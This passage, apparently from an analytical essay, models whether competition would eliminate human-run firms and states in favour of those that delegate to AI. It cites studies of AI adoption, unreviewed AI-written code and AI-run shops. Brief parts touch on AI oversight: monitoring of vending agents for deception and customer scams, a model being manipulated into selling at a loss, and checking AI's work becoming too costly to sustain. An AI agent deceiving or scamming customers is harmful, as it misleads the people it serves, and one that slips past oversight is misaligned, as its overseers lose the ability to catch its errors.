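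4. A decline from half to 1% requires a fall of 4.595. Dividing this by 0.0152 gives 302 years.

Recalculating the cut-off each year, as the industry becomes more efficient, shortens this to about 290 years.

The decline takes longer in industries where productivity varies more. It takes about 220 years where the productivity gap is one standard deviation narrower than the US average, and about 380 years where it is one standard deviation wider. With Fox and Smeets' Danish ratio of 2.68, it takes about 460 years.

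A model that closes a tenth of firms each year is plausible. Dosi and colleagues cite evidence that about half of new firms die within five years, or about 13% a year, and older firms die less often. The calculation also assumes that newcomers copy the survivors.

The model's least realistic assumption is that firms draw new luck each year, when productivity actually carries over. Human-run firms need more luck than delegating firms to survive a cut, so the human-run survivors are luckier on average. Their extra luck is worth about 29% of the delegating firms' edge. If 70% of that luck carries over, it offsets a fifth of the edge in the next year's cut, and more builds up in later years. By a rough calculation, delegating firms would then need about 400 years to take over.

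Actual closures depend on efficiency far less than they do under the strict rule, where 10.7% of human-run firms and 9.3% of delegating firms close in the first year. Foster and colleagues' estimate implies that a 2% gain in efficiency lowers a plant's chance of closing by only about 0.07 percentage points over five years. At that rate, closures alone would take more than 20,000 years to reduce the human-run share to 1%. Errors in measuring productivity probably make the estimate too low, but they would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

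In high-tech manufacturing, where the spread is about 0.40, a 2% edge is a twentieth of the spread. Based on Decker and colleagues' figures for the 2000s, delegating plants would then grow about 0.45 points faster each year in young firms and 0.15 points faster in mature ones.

| Basis for a 2% edge | Yearly fall in log odds | Years from half to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth close strictly by rank | 0.0152 | 300 |
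| Growth and closure, young high-tech firms, 1990s | 0.0079 | 580 |
| Growth and closure, young high-tech firms, 2000s | 0.0045 | 1,030 |
| Growth and closure, mature high-tech firms, 2000s | 0.0015 | 3,100 |
| US retail, 1977–2007, scaled down to a 2% edge | 0.0015 | 3,000 |
| Closure alone, from Foster and colleagues | 0.0002 | over 20,000 |

The rows for mature firms and for retail are the better guides over a thousand years, because no firm stays young that long. They agree closely, though partly by chance, since they come from different industries and methods. The larger numbers are not forecasts, because the edge would change over centuries, along with almost everything else about an industry.

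### Why inefficient firms last

A firm that has already paid for its factory can keep running long after a better rival appears. Suppose a cement maker's full cost is $100 a tonne, of which $25 is the cost of building the kiln. Once the kiln is built, the firm does better to run it than to close as long as the price is above $75. A rival with a full cost of $98 can drive the price down to $98 without forcing the older firm to close. The older firm won't earn enough to replace its kiln, but a kiln can last for decades. Cash reserves have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because they can cover several years of losses.

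Cheap credit can be worth as much as better management. A firm that owes $50 million saves $1 million a year if it pays 4% interest instead of 6%, the same advantage that delegating firms had in the example of 10,000 firms. According to *Low firm productivity*, a study of bank lending in the euro area, loans within sectors shifted towards less productive firms during the COVID-19 pandemic. Government guarantees supported this lending, and banks with weaker balance sheets lent more to such firms. A subsidy can thus keep an inefficient firm open even if nobody intended it to.

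Customers also move slowly to new plants. In *The Slow Growth of New Plants*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2016) asked why new plants are much smaller than established ones and take so long to catch up. The new plants were no less efficient, but they had fewer customers and had to build up demand over time, even in markets for commodity-like products. If a newcomer starts at a third of an established rival's size and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year, it is still less than two thirds as large after five years.

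The same delay protects human-run firms from cheaper rivals that delegate to AI. A new accounting firm that runs on AI may do the work for less from its first day, but its potential clients already have accountants who know their business.

None of these protections requires a firm to stay human-run. The family that owns the cement works can use the extra years its old kiln gives it to keep people in charge or to adopt the rival's software. A lender that keeps a weak firm alive may even insist that it cut costs by delegating to software.

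### What would make it faster

A larger edge greatly shortens the 300 years. Under the same yearly cut, a 10% edge brings human-run firms down to 1% in just over 50 years, and a 35% edge, like that of the retail chains, does so in about 14 years.

Growth among successful firms adds to the effect of closures among unsuccessful ones. If delegating firms also expanded 1% a year faster than human-run ones, the log odds would fall by about 0.025 a year instead of 0.015, and the 300 years would become about 180.

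The edge may also widen. Suppose delegating firms gain another 2% on human-run ones every year, because AI systems improve and the human-run firms stand still. Under the strict cut by rank, the human-run share falls to 1% in about 20 years, when the delegating firms are nearly 50% more productive. Under the weaker response that Dosi and colleagues measured, the same widening edge raises delegating firms' annual sales growth by only about 0.4 percentage points. After 20 years, they would have about 52% of the market.

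That estimate probably stops holding before the 20 years are over, because it is based on ordinary differences between competing firms. A cement maker whose costs fell in line with a 50% gain in productivity could produce a tonne for about $67. If enough such firms entered the market to push the price that low, a human-run rival with running costs of $75 a tonne would lose money on every sale and have to close its kiln, however new it was.

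## Do states live or die by their rank?

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states live under anarchy, meaning that no authority above them enforces rules or comes to their aid, so each has to look after itself. States that do this less effectively than others will suffer, and when some do relatively well, the rest must copy them or fail. Waltz adapted the argument from market economics, with states in place of firms.

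He remarked, though, that few states die while many firms do, and that he would bet on the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and perhaps even Uganda to outlast companies such as Ford, IBM and Shell over the next hundred years. The Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later, while all three companies are still in business.

A state that falls behind may therefore cease to exist or reorganise itself to catch up. The historical evidence for these two outcomes is very different.

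### How much does extra strength help?

Economists who study conflict often use a formula for the chance of winning. If two sides have fighting strengths F₁ and F₂, the first wins with probability

F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is, or how reliably greater strength leads to victory. It might be low in mountains, where a slightly larger army has little advantage, and high in open country.

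A state that is 2% stronger than its rival wins 50.5% of the time if m is 1, 54.9% if m is 10, and 87.9% if m is 100. The same 2% advantage can therefore have almost no effect or nearly decide the outcome, much as a small edge in profit could for firms. The logarithm of the odds is m times the logarithm of the strength ratio, so m has the same role as β in the copying rule.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that this formula, which Gordon Tullock had used for lobbying contests, is one of two basic possibilities. His 1989 note compared it with a version in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. Suppose 102 ships face 100, and under the difference formula each ship by which one fleet outnumbers the other raises the logarithm of its odds of winning by 0.01. The larger fleet wins 50.5% of the time. If both fleets grow tenfold,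 to 1,020 and 1,000 ships, the larger one wins 55% of the time, whereas under the ratio formula its chances don't change.

Under the ratio formula, a state that doesn't arm always loses to an armed opponent. But under the difference formula, a state with no ships would still win 27% of the time against one with 100, so a weak state may do better to spend its money on something else.

### When winners take the losers' resources

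A firm that beats a rival gets some of its customers, while a state that conquers another gets land, taxpayers and soldiers that it can use in the next war. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, modeled when anarchy, a system of independent rivals, can last. Each side in the model divides its effort between producing things and fighting over resources. Anarchy lasts only if fighting is not too decisive and both sides earn more than the minimum they need to live on. Otherwise it may give way to hierarchy or to amorphy, a condition with no lasting order.

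A simple calculation shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose two states each start with half of a territory and redivide it every round in the proportions the formula gives. Both spend the same fraction of their resources on the army, but one gets 2% more strength for its money.

| Decisiveness m | Share the weaker state ends up with | Rounds until it holds only 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5% | never |
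| 0.9 | 45.6% | never |
| 0.99 | 12.3% | never |
| 1 | nothing | 232 |
| 2 | nothing | 7 |

If m is below 1, a state gets a less than proportional return on the territory it gains, so its gains shrink each round and the border settles. If m is 1, the edge builds up at the same pace as the 2% growth gap between firms, which also took 232 years. If m is above 1, each gain produces a larger one. Hirshleifer's condition for anarchy to last therefore determines whether a state with a 2% disadvantage loses a strip of land or all of its territory.

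Conquest can also compound luck, which this calculation leaves out. Suppose instead that the winner of each war takes everything the loser had, m is 1, and a state fights three neighbours in turn, each as large as the state was at the start. With a 2% edge, it wins the first war 50.5% of the time. If it wins, it is about twice as strong as the second neighbour and wins that war 67% of the time. If it wins again, it wins the third war 75% of the time. Its chance of winning all three is 25.5%, compared with 25% for a state without an edge.

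The first victory doubles the winner's resources, while the edge adds only 2%. So when decisiveness is low, conquest mostly amplifies the first winner's luck, and the resulting empire is weak evidence that it was better governed. If decisiveness (m) is 10, the 2% edge raises the chance of winning all three wars from 50% to 55%, because whoever wins the first war is almost certain to win the other two.

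Conquered territory can also weaken the conqueror. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes a model that uses the same formula. Each year, the leading community of every polity decides whether to attack its weakest neighbour, and is less likely to attack if war is costly. But subordinate communities can rebel, and when a village secedes, the communities under it leave too. Polities in the model therefore grow by conquest and break up again instead of merging into a single empire.

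The density of the system also seems to matter. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition produces larger but looser empires in thinly connected systems and larger, more centralised states in dense ones, provided that rulers value independence. It also casts doubt on the idea that foreign rivals make rulers collect more from their subjects, since rulers have reasons to maximise their resources with or without a foreign threat.

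### Kings, taxes and gunpowder

Early modern Europe is the usual evidence for selection among states, because its rulers were nearly always at war. The economic historian Philip Hoffman treated these wars as a tournament in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). In his model, two rulers compete for a prize such as land, trade or glory. Each must first pay a fixed cost, for example to set up a navy and the taxes to fund it, and then decides how much to spend on fighting. The chance of winning follows the formula with m equal to 1.

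If both rulers raise money equally easily, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on fighting, and both enter if the prize is at least four times the fixed cost. A ruler who has to pay three times as much as the other for the same forces would win only a quarter of the time, and enters only if the prize is at least 16 times the fixed cost. If the prize is smaller, the weaker ruler stays out and there is no war.

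Hoffman argues that Europe gained its military lead because its rulers kept entering the tournament, and their spending on gunpowder weapons led to better ones. As evidence, he shows that guns became cheaper relative to other goods. He also observes that kings of the major powers rarely lost their thrones after losing a foreign war, which helps to explain why they fought so often. The tournament that drove so much innovation was therefore usually not a contest for survival, at least for these rulers.

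Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, asked why frequent war built strong states in some places but not others. In their model, two rulers decide how far to centralise taxes, which means buying off or fighting local nobles. War uses up both rulers' revenue, and the winner collects all later revenue. Their version of m, λ, measures how much money matters for winning.

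When two rulers are equally placed, each one's equilibrium revenue is what it would raise in peacetime multiplied by 1 + θ(λ − 3)/4, where θ is the probability of war. Suppose each would raise 100 in a peaceful world and the probability of war is a half. If λ is 1, each raises only 75, because a ruler is reluctant to build up revenue that an enemy may take. If λ is 3, the threat of war makes no difference, and if λ is 5, each raises 125. The proof guarantees that a symmetric equilibrium exists only for λ up to 1, so the results for 3 and 5 assume that there is one.

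The importance of money, λ, also affects which side wants to fight. Suppose one ruler has revenue of 100 and the other 50, and a war would destroy a tenth of the total, leaving 135 for the winner. If λ is 0.5, the poorer ruler wins 41% of the time and expects 56 from a war, so it attacks. If λ is 1, the poorer ruler expects 45 and the richer one 90, so neither wants a war. If λ is 3, the richer ruler wins 89% of the time and expects 120, so it attacks. When money matters little, war tends to move resources from rich to poor, which is the opposite of selection for strength.

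When rulers are unequal, a rise in λ leads rulers of united countries to invest more in state capacity, while rulers of divided ones conclude that they are unlikely to win and stop trying. All of them build up their capacity only when λ is very large.

Gennaioli and Voth tested these predictions on 374 battles fought in Europe between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger advantage in revenue didn't help. After 1650, its chance of winning was up to three times that of a poorer opponent. They attribute the change to expensive new fortresses and standing armies. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the revenue advantage raised the richer side's chance of winning from 54.5% to 62.8%. The comparison between periods is less certain, because their main estimate for the years before 1650 uses only 38 battles.

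A rough conversion of these estimates gives a decisiveness of about 0.7 for the whole period and about 1 after 1650. At a decisiveness of 1, a power with 2% more revenue than its opponent would win about 50.5% of their battles. Luck partly cancels out over many battles, so a war can be somewhat more decisive than a single battle. If a war went to whichever side won most of 101 independent battles, the richer power would win it 54% of the time. Revenue is only one part of a power's strength, so these figures are a rough guide to scale.

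Large gaps did matter. Poland's total revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5% of it in 1780, and its neighbours eventually divided the entire country among themselves. Between 1500 and 1780, England's taxes per person rose from 1.5 days of urban wages to 15.5, while the Ottoman Empire's fell from 1.7 to 1.5.

Gennaioli and Voth found signs that weaker states were giving up, as the model predicted. Among 17 European states, the chance that a country's tax burden would fall from one half-century to the next rose from 12.5% before 1650 to 33% afterwards for divided countries, and from zero to 12.5% for united ones. They present these results as correlations that fit their theory, not as proof that military change caused the increases.

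Conquest was profitable. Frederick the Great of Prussia extracted enough from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania to cover a third to a half of the cost of the Seven Years War, and Prussia more than doubled tax collection in Silesia after taking it from Austria. But countries assembled from many earlier states raised much less tax per person, and no very large state raised a lot per person. Spain taxed its Castilian heartland heavily, but its attempts to tax other regions encouraged them to secede.

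In the model, the loser of a war gets nothing. Gennaioli and Voth call this a simplification and note that few states disappeared entirely. Most losers gave up a province or a colony, or paid an indemnity, and survived.

### How often do states die?

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal writes in *State Death* (2007) that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. From 1816 to 2007, that is an average loss of three to four states in a thousand each year, compared with about 130 in a thousand for new firms.

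The mildest rank rule in the earlier table, which removes the worst tenth of competitors every year, would eliminate half of them within seven years. Since 1816, states have disappeared at a rate equivalent to one such cut about every 29 years. At that rate, even if rank alone decided which states disappeared, human-run states would take more than 6,000 years to fall from half of all states to 1% against rivals with an edge of a tenth of the spread of luck.

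A state's survival also depends a great deal on its location, as Fazal shows. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most likely to die, because each rival fears that the other will take them first. Poland lay between Prussia, Russia and Austria, which had divided up all its territory by 1795. San Marino, then a republic of a few thousand people on an Italian hilltop, is still independent.

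States also end without conquest. In a passage from her book quoted in *what's the difference?* (2022), Fazal gives Germany and Yemen as examples of voluntary unification and the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia as examples of voluntary dissolution, and writes that such cases now far outnumber violent deaths. When the Soviet Union dissolved, it had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. A rule that removes the lowest-ranked states would have removed almost every other country first, although one can argue that military competition with the United States exhausted the Soviet Union.

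The number of states has also grown. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because colonies became independent. Top-share survival seems unlikely in a field that has grown this much.

### What changed after 1945?

Violent state death became rare after the Second World War. North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is one of the few likely cases. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months.

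Fazal attributes the survival of weak states to a norm against conquest, which she thinks the United States has imposed on other countries. The League of Nations had already set out the norm in its Covenant, but few governments enforced it before 1945. On this account, a weak state can fall behind its neighbours and still survive because a powerful country objects to its conquest. Fazal warned that violent state deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

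*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) tests whether the norm against conquest made state death less likely in the developing world after 1945, and does not confirm this for recognised states. State death did become less likely there, but only among territorial contenders, groups that control territory without being recognised as sovereign. This is odd if the norm is responsible, because a norm between states is supposed to protect states. The original finding therefore depends on including the developed world, where the countries that fought two world wars stopped annexing one another.

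Nuclear weapons also date from 1945. A country with a few dozen warheads, such as North Korea, can threaten an invader with more damage than any territory is worth, even if it ranks near the bottom in income and conventional forces. Nuclear weapons weaken the link between rank and survival for the countries that have them and for those a nuclear power protects.

Alliances have a similar effect, because a stronger ally can protect a low-ranked state. Suppose a country has a strength of 5, its hostile neighbour has 100, and m is 1. Alone, the small country would win a war 4.8% of the time. With an ally that also has a strength of 100, it would win slightly more than half the time, and the neighbour would have much less reason to attack.

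The norm, nuclear deterrence and the large standing alliances all took hold within a few years of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Very small states show that a state can survive without being strong. In *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2017), the political scientist Jason Sharman concluded that the international environment is much more forgiving of weakness than the theory assumes, and that states with tiny populations can hand functions such as defence or currency to larger ones. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) presents a formal model of a related idea. It gives a polity separate stocks of capacity, such as armed forces, courts and tax offices, and of recognition, meaning diplomatic support and legitimacy abroad. A polity can therefore have a lot of recognition while its institutions remain weak.

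Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the most serious recent sign that these protections may be weakening. That September, Russia declared four Ukrainian provinces annexed. In October, 143 members of the United Nations General Assembly voted to reject the annexation and 5 voted against the resolution. The norm did not prevent the invasion, and Ukraine had neither nuclear weapons nor a defence treaty with the countries that later armed it. It has lost territory but has remained a state. If several more attempts at annexation succeeded, the record since 1945 would become a poor guide to whether states survive, and the calculations for Hirshleifer's model would become more relevant.

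### Changing to keep up

Few states disappear because they rank low, but many have changed how they are governed because they were losing. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, the Prussian government abolished serfdom, opened the officer corps to commoners and rebuilt the army. Prussia survived without some of its old institutions. This process, called conversion, can happen quickly because no state has to die.

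A form of government can disappear in the same way. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, asked why sovereign territorial states replaced rivals such as leagues of trading cities. One reason was efficiency. Territorial states standardised weights and measures within their borders, which went along with a greater capacity to wage war. Recognition also mattered, because rulers of territorial states preferred to deal with governments that could make commitments for a defined territory. The Hanseatic League, an association of northern European trading towns, lost out on both counts, though its member cities Hamburg and Lübeck still exist.

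*Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in International Studies Quarterly (2024), examines more generally how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. Technology changes which structures give a state an advantage. Cavalry warfare favours rulers who can call on landowners with horses, while mass infantry warfare favours rulers who can count, tax and train the whole population. If AI systems came to do much of the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, rulers would depend less on those people, and competition might stop favouring states that look after them.

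Countries respond more to competition when they have close rivals. Over the past 200 years, they have adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. Leaders who worried about foreign competition also tended to pursue policies that promoted adoption. This fits Lazear and Rosen's contest model, in which extra effort raises the chance of winning most when the two sides are level, and Gennaioli and Voth's finding that countries far behind tend to give up.

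*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists several other conditions that scholars have proposed for military rivalry to strengthen a state, including an already capable government, a population dense enough to make land worth defending, and enough unity to pool resources. Rivalries in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa often lacked these conditions. The pressure on human-run states to delegate is therefore likely to be strongest among a few great powers of similar strength, and weak in much of the rest of the world.

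*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how this pressure could arise even if no state wants to dominate. Each government tries to preserve its power relative to its rivals because it cannot be sure others will help it, and AI might affect both its economy and its army. Politicians already use this argument, and Chatham House notes that opponents of slowing AI development often object that losing the race would be an existential risk.

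The pressure to delegate is easiest to see in military decisions. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 28 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 800 metres a second. It will arrive in 35 seconds. If officers take 20 seconds to identify it and approve a response, the ship has 15 seconds left to launch an interceptor. Letting software approve the response would leave the full 35 seconds. If a rival's missiles get faster, even an admiral who would prefer to keep people in charge has a strong reason to delegate this decision.

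The think tank CNAS (2021) argued that competition over military AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race but still carries risks, including that warfare will become faster and leave less room for human control. If both sides delegate decisions to AI, neither gains rank over the other, as with Lazear and Rosen's equal workers, and both lose time to think.

The missile example explains why a navy would delegate one decision, but not why a country would cease to exist if its navy didn't. It also doesn't explain why a government would hand over slower decisions, such as whether to go to war or how to spend its budget, where a delay of a few days rarely harms the government.

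How much a state gains from delegating also depends on its officials. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, calls bureaucracy a vital and neglected factor alongside computing power, energy, talent and capital. A government with good records, clear procedures and competent staff can put an AI system to use sooner than one without them. A state with a poor civil service may face pressure to delegate but gain little from it, rather like the divided kingdoms that faced richer enemies and couldn't raise the taxes to match them.

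## How large is the gain from handing decisions to AI, and can rivals copy it?

If a manager asks an AI system for a price list and then decides whether to use it, humans still run the firm. If the system sets prices without anyone's approval, the firm has delegated that decision. Surveys usually count both as firms that use AI, but the argument about elimination depends on the distinction.

Suppose that, for the same cost, a firm without AI produces 100 units, one whose staff use AI tools produces 104, and one that lets AI decide produces 105. The firm without AI is at a clear disadvantage, but the firm whose staff use AI tools trails the AI-run firm by only about 1%, and might be ahead if delegation leads to expensive mistakes. Nearly all the evidence so far compares firms without AI to firms whose staff use it.

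### What firms gain from using AI

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or 2.25% in the US. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so few can have handed many of their own decisions to it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also describe adoption as widespread but shallow at most firms, with a focus on subscriptions.

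Executives can misjudge their own firms, so company accounts are a useful check. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used survey answers and accounts from about 12,000 European firms. Successful firms may adopt AI more readily, so simply comparing users with non-users would mislead. Instead, the study matched each European firm with similar American firms and used their adoption rate to predict the European firm's. A European firm's own success can't have caused American firms to adopt AI. On this estimate, adoption raised output per worker by 4%, with the gains concentrated in medium and large firms. The estimate is too high if some unmeasured change, such as a new kind of machinery, raised both American adoption and European productivity.

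Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% gain in output per worker to firms investing more capital per worker, so the cost advantage is less than 4%. If an employee produces $100,000 a year and $3,000 of extra software raises that by $4,000, the firm gains $1,000. The data end in 2024, before most current systems existed, and the survey counted big data analytics together with AI. Some firms said they had organised their entire business around the technology, which is closer to handing decisions to AI, but the study grouped them with firms that used it only in parts of the business.

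In the earlier calculation for US factories, where the least productive tenth close each year, a 2% edge took about 300 years to reduce human-run firms from half of an industry to 1%. A 1.4% edge would take about 430 years, and a 4% edge about 150. The calculation counts the whole gain from using AI as a gain from delegation, so these times would be longer if only part of the gain came from delegation.

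### More code than software

Gains are much larger in software development, where AI tools are most advanced. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before the company adopts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

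Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise their numbers by splitting work into smaller pieces. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

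Counting pull requests can overstate the gain from AI, because customers pay for finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases of finished software by only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the four online stores studied, but total use of new apps did not increase.

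A company that spends a quarter of its budget on developers and uses AI tools to get 30% more releases from each could ship as much as before for about 6% less, not counting the price of the tools. That is a considerable advantage, but any human-run firm can get it by buying the same tools.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Suppose that finished software depends equally on the amount of code, A, and on human effort in reviewing and releasing it, H, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

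(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24, and no further increase in A can raise it above 1.26. This is why faster coding alone soon stops helping. If AI also did the reviewing and releasing, so that H rose to 2.8 as well, output would rise to 2.8. The equal weights in the formula are invented, and the real model has several such steps in a row.

On this reasoning, the gains from using AI tools could be modest even if the gain from delegating the remaining human steps is large. A human-run firm could not match the larger gain by buying better tools, because its own approvals would be the bottleneck. The calculation assumes that AI reviews code as well as people do.

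### Code that nobody reviews

The company that He and colleagues studied provides some evidence on this assumption, because it delegated part of its code review to AI. The volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

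Because the volume tripled, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But about nine times as many received no human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. A person still submitted each change, even when AI had written it.

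Other projects are more willing to skip review when a mistake would matter less. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that sometimes merge changes without review, 69% of tests written by AI agents were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes written by agents. For changes written by people, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type of change.

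Removing people from both writing and reviewing code seems to work less well. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden* (2026) found that projects merged changes about 4% faster when GitHub's AI reviewer had examined them. When a bot had also written the change, the rate of merging was 21.5% lower than for changes without the AI reviewer. This may be because bots write worse code or because maintainers trust it less.

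### Shops with an AI manager

A software company that automates some of its reviews still has human managers. The clearest experiments in running a whole business with AI have involved small shops and vending machines.

IntuitionLabs reports that in a simulated vending business, versions of Gemini and Grok earned thousands of dollars on average, against a human baseline of $844, although every model did much worse in some runs. But when Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of its Claude model in charge of a small real shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, the shop lost money. Employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic also reports that the model passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online.

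The shop improved in its next phase, when Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and added an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable, with discounts down by about 80% and half as many giveaways. Anthropic made all three changes at once, so any of them might have caused the improvement.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since opened larger shops and cafés with no human decision-makers. The lead agent at one café advertised a barista's job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). In San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it hired staff successfully but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. RetailOwner put the shop's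 revenue at only $2,000 soon after it opened. One of the founders said Luna could do each task individually but might lack some strategic ability needed to turn a profit.

These shops show that AI agents can now run a business, even if they run it badly. Nobody ran matching shops with human managers, so the results don't measure any efficiency gain from AI. The shops also used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones might do better.

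Measuring a small edge properly would take many shops. Suppose a retail chain randomly assigned AI managers to some of its shops, and this gave those shops an edge of a tenth of the spread of luck. The chain would need about 1,570 shops of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting that edge in one year's profits at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the edge equalled the whole spread, fewer than 20 of each would be enough. A large advantage from delegation would therefore be obvious quickly, while owners could fail to notice the small edge in the running example for years.

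### What checking costs

One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* gives an example of how much time checking AI's work takes. A task takes an expert seven hours, AI does it well 72% of the time, and the expert spends an hour evaluating each result. If the expert redoes the bad results by hand, AI saves about three hours per task on average, counting the time spent on instructions. The 72% figure is for GPT-5.2, which newer models have surpassed.

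Checking becomes less worthwhile as AI fails less often. On the same figures, an expert facing a 28% failure rate spends an average of 3.6 hours checking for each bad result found, plus seven hours redoing the work. Checking is therefore worthwhile if a bad result would do the firm more harm than losing 10.6 hours of the expert's work. If AI succeeded 99% of the time, the expert would spend 100 hours checking for each failure, and the threshold would rise to 107 hours. Few firms would then check advertising copy, but a hospital would still check drug doses.

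Reliable AI also makes it harder to keep checkers alert. Suppose an employee needs $5 to make up for the effort of checking a result properly. If one result in ten is bad, a bonus of $50 per error found is enough, but if one in a thousand is bad, the bonus has to be $5,000. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites Bastani and Cachon, who also conclude that paying for effective oversight becomes prohibitively expensive as AI improves.

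*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models how employees might delegate too much. In its example, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and AI 65%. A success gains the worker 8 points and the employer 14, while a failure loses the worker 6 and the employer 12. Suppose the worker is poor at spotting AI's errors, so checking isn't worth the effort, and doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to 1.41 points. Doing it by hand is then worth 3.09 points to the worker and handing it to AI is worth 3.10, so the worker delegates everything. The task's value to the employer falls from about 7.1 points to 4.9. If the effort were equivalent to 1.39 points, the worker would do everything by hand. A tiny change in the effort of human work can therefore cause a sudden switch to AI that makes the firm less efficient.

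Customers may not report errors that a company doesn't check for. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that when customers can't tell whether AI made a decision, or can't easily complain, a company may learn about its mistakes only when customers leave. The company is also responsible for incorrect information its software gives customers. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

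Agents that can spend money or send messages also need monitoring. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven AI-run vending machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales. The company monitored the agents for deception, attempts to scam customers and inappropriate emails. For a business that small, monitoring could easily cost more than the profit.

### Who hands over decisions

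Some owners hesitate to delegate even when they think AI is capable. According to Antoine Buteau's summary, *Delegating to AI* (2026), by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning, surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups. On average, founders who used AI thought they would need 55% more employees to produce the same output without it, but the median answer was 17% and the most common was zero. The average was 91% among founders who had formally built AI into their firm's workflows and 24% among those whose staff used it informally. These are guesses by founders who chose how their firms used AI, so they don't show that formal integration caused the savings.

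Colaiacovo and Koning also asked the founders how likely they were to assign customer service to people alone (42% on average), AI alone (39%) or people working with AI (74%). They then gave the founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. The optimistic information raised founders' estimates of what AI could do by about five percentage points, and their willingness to use AI alone by about four. Founders with similar views about AI's abilities still differed widely in how much they would delegate, so better AI will probably increase delegation without persuading everyone.

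Some firms reverse their decision to hand work to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but according to The State of Brand, it was rehiring by mid-2025.

### Conversion and closure

Human-run firms can switch to AI before competition forces them to close if they can buy the same system as their rivals. To see whether closure or conversion matters more, we can use the version of the running example in which the worst-performing tenth of firms close each year and newcomers copy survivors, and assume that a fixed share of the remaining human-run firms also convert each year.

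| Human-run firms that convert each year | Years until human-run firms fall from half to 1% | Share of the decline due to conversion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 236 | 0% |
| 1% | 146 | 41% |
| 5% | 57 | 78% |
| 10% | 32 | 88% |
| 20% | 16 | 94% |

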